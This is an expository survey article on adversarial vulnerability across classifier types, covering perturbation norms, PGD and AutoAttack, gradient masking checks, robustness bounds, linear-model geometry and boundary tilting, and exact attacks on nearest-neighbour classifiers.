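# Adversarial vulnerability across model classes, from linear models to vision transformers

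## Adversarial examples and how to compare model classes fairly

A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, while the true label stays the same. On images the change is often too small for a person to notice. Battista Biggio and colleagues and Christian Szegedy and colleagues both published such attacks in 2013, and researchers have since found them for almost every kind of classifier, from linear models with a few weights to vision transformers with tens of millions.

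A model class is a family of classifiers that all compute their decisions in the same way. A linear model adds up weighted features, a nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest stored example, a decision tree sends the input through a series of thresholds, and a convolutional network passes small filters over an image. If all these classes fail under small changes to the input, the cause may be something they share, such as the data, but if some are much more robust than others, the cause may be how they compute. The obvious test is to train several classes on the same data, attack each one and compare the results. This comparison is easy to get wrong, and published robustness figures have often turned out to be too high.

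### Measuring a small change

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example of an input x as an input x′ that is close to x but that the classifier labels incorrectly. Distance is usually measured in one of four norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any feature, ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the change, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes and ℓ0 is the number of changed features. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. The minimal perturbation of an input is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently.

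Suppose an input has two features, x = (0.9, 0.8), and classifier A labels it positive because its score, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 = 0.9, is above zero. The minimal perturbation in ℓ∞ lowers both features by 0.9/(3 + 4) ≈ 0.129, which brings the score to zero. In ℓ2 the minimal perturbation is 0.9/5 = 0.18, where 5 is the Euclidean length of the weights (3, 4). In ℓ1 it is 0.9/4 = 0.225, and it changes only the second feature, which has the larger weight. Classifier B uses only the first feature and labels an input positive when x₁ is above 0.74, so its minimal perturbation is 0.16 in all three norms.

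| Norm | Classifier A | Classifier B | More robust on this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.129 | 0.16 | B |
| ℓ2 | 0.18 | 0.16 | A |
| ℓ1 | 0.225 | 0.16 | A |
| ℓ0 | 1 feature | 1 feature | neither |

Neither ranking is wrong. A claim that one model class is more robust than another has no definite meaning until it names the norm.

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every attack within the budget. If a classifier labels nine of ten inputs correctly, but perturbations within the budget can make it mislabel four of those nine, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) plot robust accuracy against the budget ε, giving a curve that starts at clean accuracy when ε = 0 and falls as ε grows. They also distinguish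 fixed-budget attacks, which search for the worst error within ε, from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that causes any error.

### How an attack searches

Most published figures come from projected gradient descent (PGD), a fixed-budget attack. It is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full access to the model. PGD needs the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attack starts at the clean image or at a random point within the budget, moves every pixel one step in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has left the budget or the valid range, and repeats. In the ℓ∞ case one step is

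xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the budget. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses typical settings: 20 steps, α = 0.25ε and three random restarts, with an input counted as broken if any restart succeeds. A single step without the repetition is the older fast gradient sign method.

PGD depends on choices that an evaluator can get wrong, such as the step size and the loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to remove those choices. It runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that start with a step of twice the budget and halve it whenever progress stalls, continuing from the best point so far. One raises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm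 of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. The other uses a loss that divides one difference between logits (the raw scores that the classifier converts into probabilities) by another, so that their scale cancels. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest successful change. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that tries random changes and uses only the model's output scores.

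Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random component. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. It has since become the usual way to measure robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark in the field.

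### Data, architecture or training

A data-level explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to the data distribution or the training sample. Durgule summarises one version, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, in which attacks exploit features that predict the label well but that a small change to the input can reverse. If that is right, switching model classes would help little, because every accurate classifier trained on the same data should fail at roughly similar perturbation budgets. An adversarial example made against one model class should also often fool the others, an effect known as transfer.

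An architecture-specific explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to how a particular model class computes its decision. For example, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that neural networks behave almost linearly, so tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the output. If an explanation of this kind is right, a class that computes its decision differently may avoid the vulnerability. A comparison should then show a large gap in robustness between classes, and the gap should remain under stronger attacks.

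On a training-level explanation the class contains a robust solution, but the objective or the optimiser picks a fragile one. This predicts large gaps within a single class, between models with the same architecture and data but different training. The main test of it is adversarial training, which means training on worst-case perturbed inputs instead of the original ones. Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average loss. Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it, chooses

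θ* = argmin_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

PGD approximates the inner maximum by producing an attacked copy of each training image, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the copies correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Athalye and colleagues measured such a network's accuracy under attack at 47% for ε = 0.031, and AutoAttack later lowered it to 44% at almost the same budget. Networks with ordinary training drop to about 0%. Training therefore explains a good part of the vulnerability of convolutional networks at this budget, but not all of it, since the same network is 87% accurate on clean images.

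In practice the three causes mix. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six classifiers to tell marked from empty bubbles on scanned ballots: a linear support vector machine (a linear model that places its boundary as far as possible from both classes), three convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They trained each one twice, first on clear marks only and then with about 424,000 artificial borderline marks added, and attacked clear bubbles both times. After training on clear marks, the linear model kept 100% robust accuracy up to an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255. Adding the borderline marks, with no change to the model class, reduced its robust accuracy to 50% at 4/255. The same addition raised the robust accuracy of VGG-16, one of the convolutional networks, from 14% to 100% at 8/255.

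The two transformers in that study also gave opposite results. When the training data included the borderline marks, CaiT kept 100% at 8/255 and Twins kept 0%. Mahmood and colleagues give only one result per network and data set, so some of this gap may be chance variation between training runs, but it still suggests that a result for one model may not hold for its class.

### Why a fair comparison is difficult

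The first obstacle to a fair comparison is that models differ in clean accuracy. A classifier that gives every input the same label is impossible to attack, so its robust accuracy equals its poor clean accuracy. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, point out that the area under a robustness curve depends on where the curve starts, which makes it an unfair measure for comparing models with different clean accuracy. A common remedy is to score only inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack, but a weak model is then tested only on inputs that are easy for it. In the ballot study, the linear model trained with borderline marks labelled 60% of the mixed validation images correctly, while Twins labelled 94% correctly. Restricting the test to inputs that every model classifies correctly ensures that all models are tested on the same inputs, but those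 inputs are an easy subset.

The norm matters for trained models as it did for classifiers A and B, so a ranking in one norm is weak evidence of how models would rank against an attacker who can choose among several. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ adversarial examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the evaluation literature, cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Worst-case accuracy over all attacks was below random guessing, even where the average had improved.

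Even with the norm and the budget fixed, a short attack can rank models in the wrong order. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, trained a linear classifier on top of each of 42 pretrained image encoders and ran PGD with 10 steps and then with 200. One vision transformer, ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its correctly classified images after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200. Another, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2.0 points between 10 and 200 steps. Across the 42 encoders, survival after 10 steps had almost no correlation with the later loss (rank correlation −0.006), and 17 encoders lost at least 20 points. Stopping early is tempting because the short attack took about two hours of GPU time and the long one took 41.

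Differences between software libraries are another source of error. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues score each attack by how close it comes to the best result from any attack they tested on the same model. A standard version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another, so two research groups could use the same named attack and get quite different results.

Model classes are hardest to compare fairly when an attack suits one class and not another. PGD needs a gradient, and a decision tree has no useful one because its output is constant between thresholds. Attacks that estimate a gradient from finite differences fail on boosted trees for the same reason. Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, criticize evaluations of ensembles, which combine several models, for relying largely on gradient attacks, although gradient-free ones suit the discrete data of security applications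 better. If a researcher runs PGD on a network and a weak substitute on a tree ensemble, the tree ensemble will look more robust even if it isn't.

### Gradient masking, step by step

Even a model class with gradients can defeat a gradient attack without being robust. In gradient masking, a model's gradients are misleading or vanish, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. Mahmood and colleagues worked through the arithmetic of one case in an undefended ResNet-20 (a convolutional network).

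For one ballot image, the network produced the logits 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "empty". To compute probabilities, the software raises e to each logit, which gives about 2.4 × 10²¹ and 8 × 10⁻²², and divides each result by their sum. The second number is too small to change the sum, and dividing it by the first gives a result below the smallest number that the format represents at normal precision. The computed probabilities are exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the logits is the difference between these probabilities and the true label, which is also 1 and 0, so it is exactly zero. Backpropagation multiplies this zero by other factors, so the gradient at the image is also zero. PGD then adds nothing to the image, and the evaluator records that the network resisted the attack.

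With borderline marks in the training data and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, ResNet-20 had a robust accuracy of 65% under the cross-entropy attack, the highest of the six models. Mahmood and colleagues then replaced the cross-entropy loss with the difference between the two logits, which does not saturate. ResNet-20's robust accuracy fell to 0%, tied with Twins for the lowest, while the other four models stayed close to 50%.

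Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence can spoil the gradient. It may contain a step with no useful derivative, involve randomness, or chain so many computations that the gradient explodes or vanishes. Rounding is an example of the first, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere, as *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes of networks with heavily rounded weights and activations. Early robustness claims for spiking and binarized networks failed because of similar problems. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven depended on spoiled gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially, either by substituting a smooth approximation for the step without a useful derivative when computing the gradient, or by averaging over the randomness.

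### Checks for masking

Most of the checks test whether a stronger attacker ever does worse than a weaker one. That should never happen, and when it does, the attack is flawed.

A black-box attack uses less information than a white-box attack, so it should not be more effective. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, one CIFAR-10 defence had a clean accuracy of 79%. FAB, which uses gradients, did not lower it, and the better of the two PGD versions lowered it to 32%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 20%, compared with the 52% robust accuracy claimed in the defence's original paper.

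A simpler test is to give the attack an unbounded budget. At ε = 255/255 the attacker can replace the image with any other, so true robust accuracy must be zero for any classifier that doesn't give every image the same answer. Under the cross-entropy attack, the ResNet-20 trained on clear ballot marks still measured 100% at that budget. Robust accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows, but for the version trained with borderline marks it rose from 17% at 4/255 to 65% at 16/255. In a related check, *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences based on image compression, replaced one model's gradient with random noise and got comparable attack results, which suggests that the real gradient carried little information.

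Transferred examples can bypass a masked gradient because the attacker computes them on a different model, called the surrogate. One 2018 defence recoded each pixel as a row of ones and zeros and had a reported accuracy of 80% under a white-box attack. Examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 67%, but a white-box attack that worked properly would have reduced it at least that far. A better attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the recoding.

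When transferred examples fail, the result is harder to interpret. *Fluently Lying* (2026) applied this check to a spiking object detector, found that transferred examples had almost no effect while white-box attacks had a strong one, and took this as evidence against masking. But a weak surrogate or a small budget can make any target look immune to transferred examples. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), PGD examples made with a robust transformer as surrogate and a budget of 16/255 fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, while at 4/255 the best attack in the study reached 14.3%.

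For some model classes, we can check an attack against the exact minimal perturbation. For a linear model, dividing the score by the length of the weights, as for classifier A, gives the exact ℓ2 distance. For tree ensembles and small networks with piecewise linear parts, mixed-integer programming, a method for optimising over yes-or-no choices and continuous quantities together, can compute the minimal perturbation. If the solver finds a perturbation of size 0.05 where the attack needed 0.3, the attack was poor. Solving time grows so quickly with model size that the method is impractical for large networks.

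A model can pass these checks without being robust. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of warning signs might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers treated it as a sufficient test. The remaining test is an adaptive attack, which someone designs for a particular model with full knowledge of how it works. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that such attacks have bypassed. No fixed procedure replaces designing these attacks, and their quality depends on the attacker's skill and patience, which may well differ from one model class to the next.

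### Upper and lower bounds

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the best known attack leaves 60% of inputs correctly classified, the true robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack may lower that bound to zero. One defence for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had a reported robust accuracy of 64%, which AutoAttack reduced to 0%. Similarly, the smallest successful perturbation found is an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires certified robustness, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. The share of test inputs that are correctly classified and have such a proof is a lower bound that holds against any attack within the budget.

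The lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy can be close when both are available. For one MNIST network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein cite a certified accuracy of 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value is known to within 0.64 points. Most comparisons between model classes use only upper bounds. For a given data set, norm and budget, we can be certain that one classifier is more robust than another only when its certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack.

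## Linear classifiers

A linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x + b, where w is the weight vector and b is the bias, and takes the label from the sign of the score. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both have this form and differ only in how training chooses w and b. Because the score changes at the same rate everywhere, a formula gives the best attack without a search.

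### The exact minimal perturbation

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. To reach the boundary, the attacker needs the smallest δ for which w·δ cancels the score. Hölder's inequality limits how far a perturbation of a given size can move it:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ₚ · ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here ‖w‖_q is called the dual norm. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Some perturbation always attains the limit, so the minimal perturbation is exactly

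|w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

Classifier A in the previous section has weights 3 and 4, and the divisors 7, 5 and 4 are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of those weights.

With an ℓ∞ budget ε, the best attack on an input with a positive score is δ = −ε·sign(w), which moves every feature by the full budget against its weight and lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. For a negative score, the sign of δ flips. A correctly classified input therefore withstands every attack within the budget if its absolute score exceeds ε‖w‖₁, and counting such inputs gives the exact robust accuracy. If features have a valid range, the attacker may change the score by less, since a black pixel, for example, cannot get darker. Multiplying w and b by ten changes neither the predicted labels nor the distances to the decision boundary, so small weights alone do not make a linear model robust.

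Suppose an image lies at an ℓ2 distance of 2 from the boundary and all n weights have the same size. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is then √n times their ℓ2 norm, so the ℓ∞ distance is 2/√n. For a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, this is about 0.071, or 18 grey levels out of 255. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, it is about 0.005, little more than one level. If all the weight is on a single pixel, the two norms are equal and the ℓ∞ distance is 2 at any image size. This exceeds a pixel's full range, so no valid image would cross the boundary.

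Adding pixels does not by itself bring the boundary closer in ℓ∞. Extra features do so only when they raise the ℓ1 norm of the weights faster than they raise the score. The earlier example kept the ℓ2 distance at 2 as the image grew. If we instead duplicate every pixel and halve every weight, the score stays the same. There are twice as many weights of half the size, so their ℓ1 norm and the ℓ∞ distance are also unchanged, while the ℓ2 distance grows by a factor of √2.

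### From spam filters to the linearity hypothesis

Linear models were also the first targets. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek in 2005, studied how spammers get past filters. A linear spam filter scores a message by adding up a weight for each word. Words common in legitimate mail have negative weights, so a spammer can append them until the score drops below the threshold. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), the early work on evasion covered only linear classifiers and others with similarly simple decision boundaries.

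*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) extended evasion to non-linear SVMs and neural networks by following the gradient of the score. For a linear model, that gradient is the weight vector w at every point. The attack easily evaded detectors of malicious PDF files. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), it exploited how easy it is to insert new objects into a PDF. The same attack made an SVM classify an obvious handwritten 3 as a 7.

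In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, a claim known as the linearity hypothesis. Researchers had at first attributed the vulnerability to extreme non-linearity. In a linear model whose n weights have average magnitude m, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change the score by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. Goodfellow et al. trained a logistic regression to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% under the sign attack at ε = 0.25.

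The linear argument extends to deep networks because they use rectified linear units and similar components, which behave almost linearly to make training easier. A network should therefore be close to linear around any given input, with its gradient in the role of w. This reasoning produced the fast gradient sign method, which is exact for logistic regression and approximate for a network. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one step gave an error rate of 99.9% on a linear classifier for all ten digits and 89.4% on a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved one image progressively further along the attack direction. The network's logits changed in nearly straight lines, and errors occurred over wide ranges of ε, rather than in the tiny pockets the older view predicted. Their explanation of why attacks transfer between models uses the same idea.

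These results show that a linear approximation is good enough to find errors, but not that the network is linear between an image and its adversarial counterpart. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that directly on networks made of linear pieces. The image and the attacked image lay on different pieces, and the attack direction crossed significantly more pieces than a random direction. The paper concludes that the linearity hypothesis rests on a false assumption. That may be too strong, because counting pieces doesn't measure how much the slope changes between them. A network is still nearly linear along a path that crosses many pieces if their slopes are similar.

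For linear models themselves, Goodfellow and colleagues were pessimistic about training as a remedy. Adversarial training of logistic regression needs no inner search, because the worst case is known. With labels y of +1 and −1, the loss on one input becomes

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

The term ε‖w‖₁ in the adversarial training loss resembles an ordinary penalty on large weights, except that it loses its effect once the model classifies the input correctly by a wide margin. A linear score cannot stay constant around each training point and still differ between classes. A network with a hidden layer can in principle do both, so "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" recommended adversarial training only for such networks.

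### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016) gave the main reply to the linearity hypothesis in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They pointed out that as the number of pixels grows, the score grows in proportion to the change an attack can make to it. To check this duplicated-pixel argument on real data, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added slight noise and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

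On some data, a linear model has no adversarial examples at all. In one constructed pair of classes, every image had random noise in its left half, and its right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to shift the right half past grey towards the other colour, and a person would then see that the class had changed too.

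Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that real data hardly vary in many directions of the input space. In an example with two features, one class is centred at −1 on the first feature and the other at +1, while the second feature is always zero. A boundary with weights (cos θ, sin θ) passing midway between the classes labels every input correctly at any tilt θ below 90°. The distance from a class centre to the boundary is cos θ, which is 1 with no tilt, 0.17 at 80° and 0.017 at 89°. Tilting the boundary doesn't change clean accuracy because the data don't vary along the second feature, but an attacker can change that feature freely.

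The same holds approximately when there is a little variance. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, Tanay and Griffin's formula gives a label change for only 0.2% of inputs when the boundary is tilted from 9° to 81°. The tilt shrinks the typical distance to the boundary about sixfold.

They measured tilt as the angle from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer mean. On the 3s and 7s, the angle depended heavily on regularisation, the penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. The angle was about 4° under the strongest regularisation and 83° under the weakest, and test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. In a version of the black-and-white task with 5% of the images replaced by pure noise, an SVM without regularisation fitted all the noise images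 and tilted by 87°. The perturbations that fooled it were barely visible and looked like noise, like those that fool deep networks.

Rescaling the features had an even larger effect. After Tanay and Griffin gave every pixel the same variance, the best SVM had a test error of 1.2% and a tilt of about 86°. After they did the same for the principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of pixels, the tilt was about 90° and a perturbation of around 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change the label. Both models were slightly more accurate on clean digits than those trained without rescaling. So a linear model can tilt by almost 90° without the higher test error that usually reveals overfitting.

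It is less clear whether deep networks fail for the same reason. Tanay and Griffin hypothesized that they do, mostly because the perturbations look alike, which is weak evidence. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would explain why adversarial examples for networks trained this way stay closer to the natural images.

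### Limits on linear and quadratic classifiers

Even with no needless tilt, the data set a limit that no training method can exceed. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived it for the average ℓ2 distance to the boundary. Take two equally common classes with means μ₊ and μ₋, and a linear classifier that makes no errors. Its average distance is w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (2‖w‖₂), which is largest when w points along the difference of the means. Hence

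average distance ≤ ½ ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂.

If b = 0 and no input has norm greater than M, an error rate of R loosens the limit by adding 2MR to the right-hand side. An accurate linear classifier must therefore be fragile whenever the class means are close together, however different the classes look to a person.

Fawzi and colleagues compare linear and quadratic classifiers on small images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, with the vertical ones slightly brighter. A linear classifier cannot detect orientation here, but it can reach perfect accuracy by adding up the brightness. On 2 × 2 images with a brightness offset of 0.05 per pixel in each direction, the average distance from an image to its decision boundary is 0.1, the best possible for an error-free linear model. A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels, can also reach perfect accuracy by responding to orientation,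 and its average distance is 0.71 at any brightness offset. Because the data and the clean accuracy are the same, the difference in this case is due entirely to the model class.

The limit for quadratic classifiers is usually higher and depends on how far the classes differ in their second moments, the averages of products of two features. On real images the advantage is less reliable. Fawzi and colleagues trained SVMs to separate handwritten 4s from 5s, with all images scaled to length 1. The linear SVM had a test error of 7% and an average minimal perturbation of 0.08, while a typical digit was 0.72 away from the nearest digit of the other class. The quadratic SVM had an error of 1% and an average minimal perturbation of 0.19. On photographs of airplanes and cars, the average minimal perturbation was 0.04 for the linear SVM and 0.03 for the quadratic one. The perturbation sizes for the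 quadratic SVMs are only upper bounds.

Random noise is far less harmful than an adversarial perturbation of the same length, because little of it lies along w. The linear SVM on digits kept its label with 99% probability under random noise of length 0.97, about twelve times the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In theory, this factor grows with the square root of the input dimension.

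### A linear model that resists attack

Results from the CARE benchmark appear to be a clear counterexample to the idea that linearity is enough to cause vulnerability. If it were, a linear model should be at least as easy to attack as a deep network trained on the same data. Zhang and colleagues trained twelve detectors on network traffic records with 80 features each. The logistic regression and the multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, both detected 98% of malicious traffic. Four gradient attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 had a success rate of 6.20% against the logistic regression and between 92% and 99% against the deep models.

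The attack success rates depend heavily on the norm:

| Attack | Budget | Logistic regression | SVM | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 6.20% | 97.93% | 99.48% |
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 6.20% | 1.55% | 97.67% |
| JSMA (changes few features) | ℓ1, 1 | 98.44% | 98.44% | 98.71% |
| HopSkipJump (sees only labels) | ℓ1, 1 | 39.79% | 99.74% | 76.56% |

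By the dual-norm formula, the ℓ∞ attack can lower the score by at most 0.05‖w‖₁, while the ℓ1 attack can lower it by the largest absolute weight. If both attacks kept to their budgets, the ℓ1 attack could do so much better only if that weight made up more than 5% of ‖w‖₁. With 80 equal weights, it would make up 1.25%. The logistic regression therefore probably relies on a few features, much like the classifier that uses a single pixel. Against an attacker who changes few features, it is no more robust than the neural network.

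The 6.20% itself could come from a failed attack. A fast gradient sign step is optimal for logistic regression only if the computed gradient hasn't rounded to zero, which happened with the ResNet-20 on ballots. Agreement from a second attack is little reassurance, since Carlini–Wagner succeeded on only 1.55% of inputs against the SVM, while a single gradient step succeeded on 97.93%. A simple check for a linear model is to count the correctly classified inputs whose scores have absolute value at most 0.05‖w‖₁.

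If the figure is right, linearity does not determine how vulnerable a model is. Linearity makes it easy to find the direction in which to perturb an input, but the distance to the boundary depends on the ratio of the score to the dual norm of the weights, which can differ widely between linear models. The SVM on ballots lost its robustness when only its training data changed. If the SVM in CARE also has a linear kernel, two linear models trained on the same traffic differ by more than 90 points under the same attack.

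Regularisation and scaling could both produce such a difference. Traffic records mix quantities such as byte counts, which can run into the millions, with yes-or-no flags. If a detector rescales each feature to the range from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.05 allows a change of 50,000 bytes in a count that runs up to a million. A feature that varies little after rescaling needs a large weight to influence the output. Strong regularisation discourages such weights, but a model with weaker regularisation may use them and tilt its boundary, as the SVMs on digits did. Scaling alone cannot explain a difference between two models that receive the same inputs, so regularisation is the likelier cause if the detectors shared their preprocessing. Retraining the logistic regression at several regularisation strengths and scalings, and computing its exact robust accuracy each time, would show how much regularisation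 and scaling each contribute.

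## Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) stores the training points instead of learning weights from them. For a new input x, it finds the k stored points closest to x, usually in Euclidean distance, and returns their most common label. With k = 1 (1-NN), it returns the label of the closest point.

### The distance to the boundary

Each training point has a cell, the region of input space closer to it than to any other training point. A 1-NN classifier gives every input in a cell the same label, so its output changes only where cells with different labels meet. Its gradient is zero everywhere else, so PGD, which relies on the gradient, cannot attack it directly.

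The wall between two cells lies on a bisector, the flat set of points equally far from both training points. Suppose the training point a has the same label as x and b has a different one. A perturbation δ brings x at least as close to b as to a when

‖x + δ − b‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − a‖².

After expanding both sides, the ‖δ‖² terms cancel, which leaves

2δ·(b − a) ≥ ‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖².

This is the condition for crossing a linear boundary with weight vector b − a, so by the formula for linear classifiers the distance from x to the bisector is

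(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖).

If x is 5 away from a and 7 away from b, and a and b are 8 apart, the distance from x to the bisector between a and b is (49 − 25)/16 = 1.5. The shortest path to the bisector runs parallel to the line from a to b. Moving straight towards b also crosses the bisector, but only after a distance of about 1.91. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the ℓ1 norm of a − b replaces the Euclidean norm in the divisor, as with linear models.

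### The exact attack on 1-NN

To enter b's cell, the attacker has to cross the bisector between b and every training point of the correct class. The distance to the farthest bisector is only a lower bound on how far the attacker must move. For example, if two bisectors are each 1.5 away and meet at a right angle, the attacker must move 2.12 to reach the corner where they meet.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, compute the exact size of the smallest perturbation δ that changes the label of an input x. For each training point b of a different class from x, they minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to x + δ being at least as close to b as to every training point of x's class. Points of other classes need no constraint, because the label also changes if one of them is closer than b. Each problem is a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective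 and linear constraints, and can be solved in polynomial time. The smallest solution over all b is the minimal perturbation. For tree ensembles and networks of rectified linear units, the same task is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

An MNIST digit has about 54,000 candidates b. The algorithm starts with the nearest and skips any candidate whose bisector bound exceeds the smallest perturbation found so far, which leaves an average of 2.5 programs to solve per digit. Over 100 test digits, the mean minimal perturbation was 1.49 in ℓ2. Moving straight towards a nearby digit of another class required a perturbation of 1.85, and moving towards the mean of another class required 4.56, so relying on class means would have overstated robustness threefold.

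For ℓ∞ attacks, linear programs replace the quadratic ones. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, 1-NN had an exact robust accuracy of 72.9%, while an attack reduced an ordinary convolutional network's accuracy to 18.3%. Because the 1-NN figure is exact, 1-NN is certainly more robust than this network at that budget. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, 1-NN led by only 21.8% to 18.2%, and its clean accuracy was 14 points lower than the network's. The network's weakness on MNIST comes largely from its training, since the certified network described earlier keeps 93% accuracy at three times the budget. Wang, Liu and colleagues also note that 1-NN has poor clean accuracy on harder images such as CIFAR-10.

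### Attacks on larger k

For k above 1, each region of constant output corresponds to a set of k training points. With 2,000 training points and k = 5, there are about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ such sets, far too many to solve a quadratic program for each. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, search only the regions that contain the nearest training points whose labels differ from the input's.

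Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, instead replace the vote with a function that has a gradient. They pick m training points xᵢ near x, half with the correct label and half with one wrong label, and minimise

Σᵢ max( wᵢ(‖xᵢ − (x + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0 ) + c‖δ‖².

Here wᵢ is 1 for a wrong label and −1 for the correct one, η is the distance from the perturbed input to its k-th neighbour, Δ is a tiny margin and c controls the penalty on large perturbations. The sum is zero when the chosen points with the wrong label are inside the radius η and those with the correct label are outside it. Because the neighbours change as the input moves, the attack updates the points and η every 20 steps. It also restarts from several nearby training points with wrong labels, in case one run gets stuck.

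On handwritten 3s and 5s, the exact attack for k = 1 took 30 hours and gave a mean distance of 2.48. The gradient attack took five minutes and gave 2.75, which is 11% above the exact value. For k = 5, the gradient attack gave 3.09, while the search by Yang and colleagues took 44 hours and gave 3.25. Neither k = 5 result can be checked against an exact value, because none is available.

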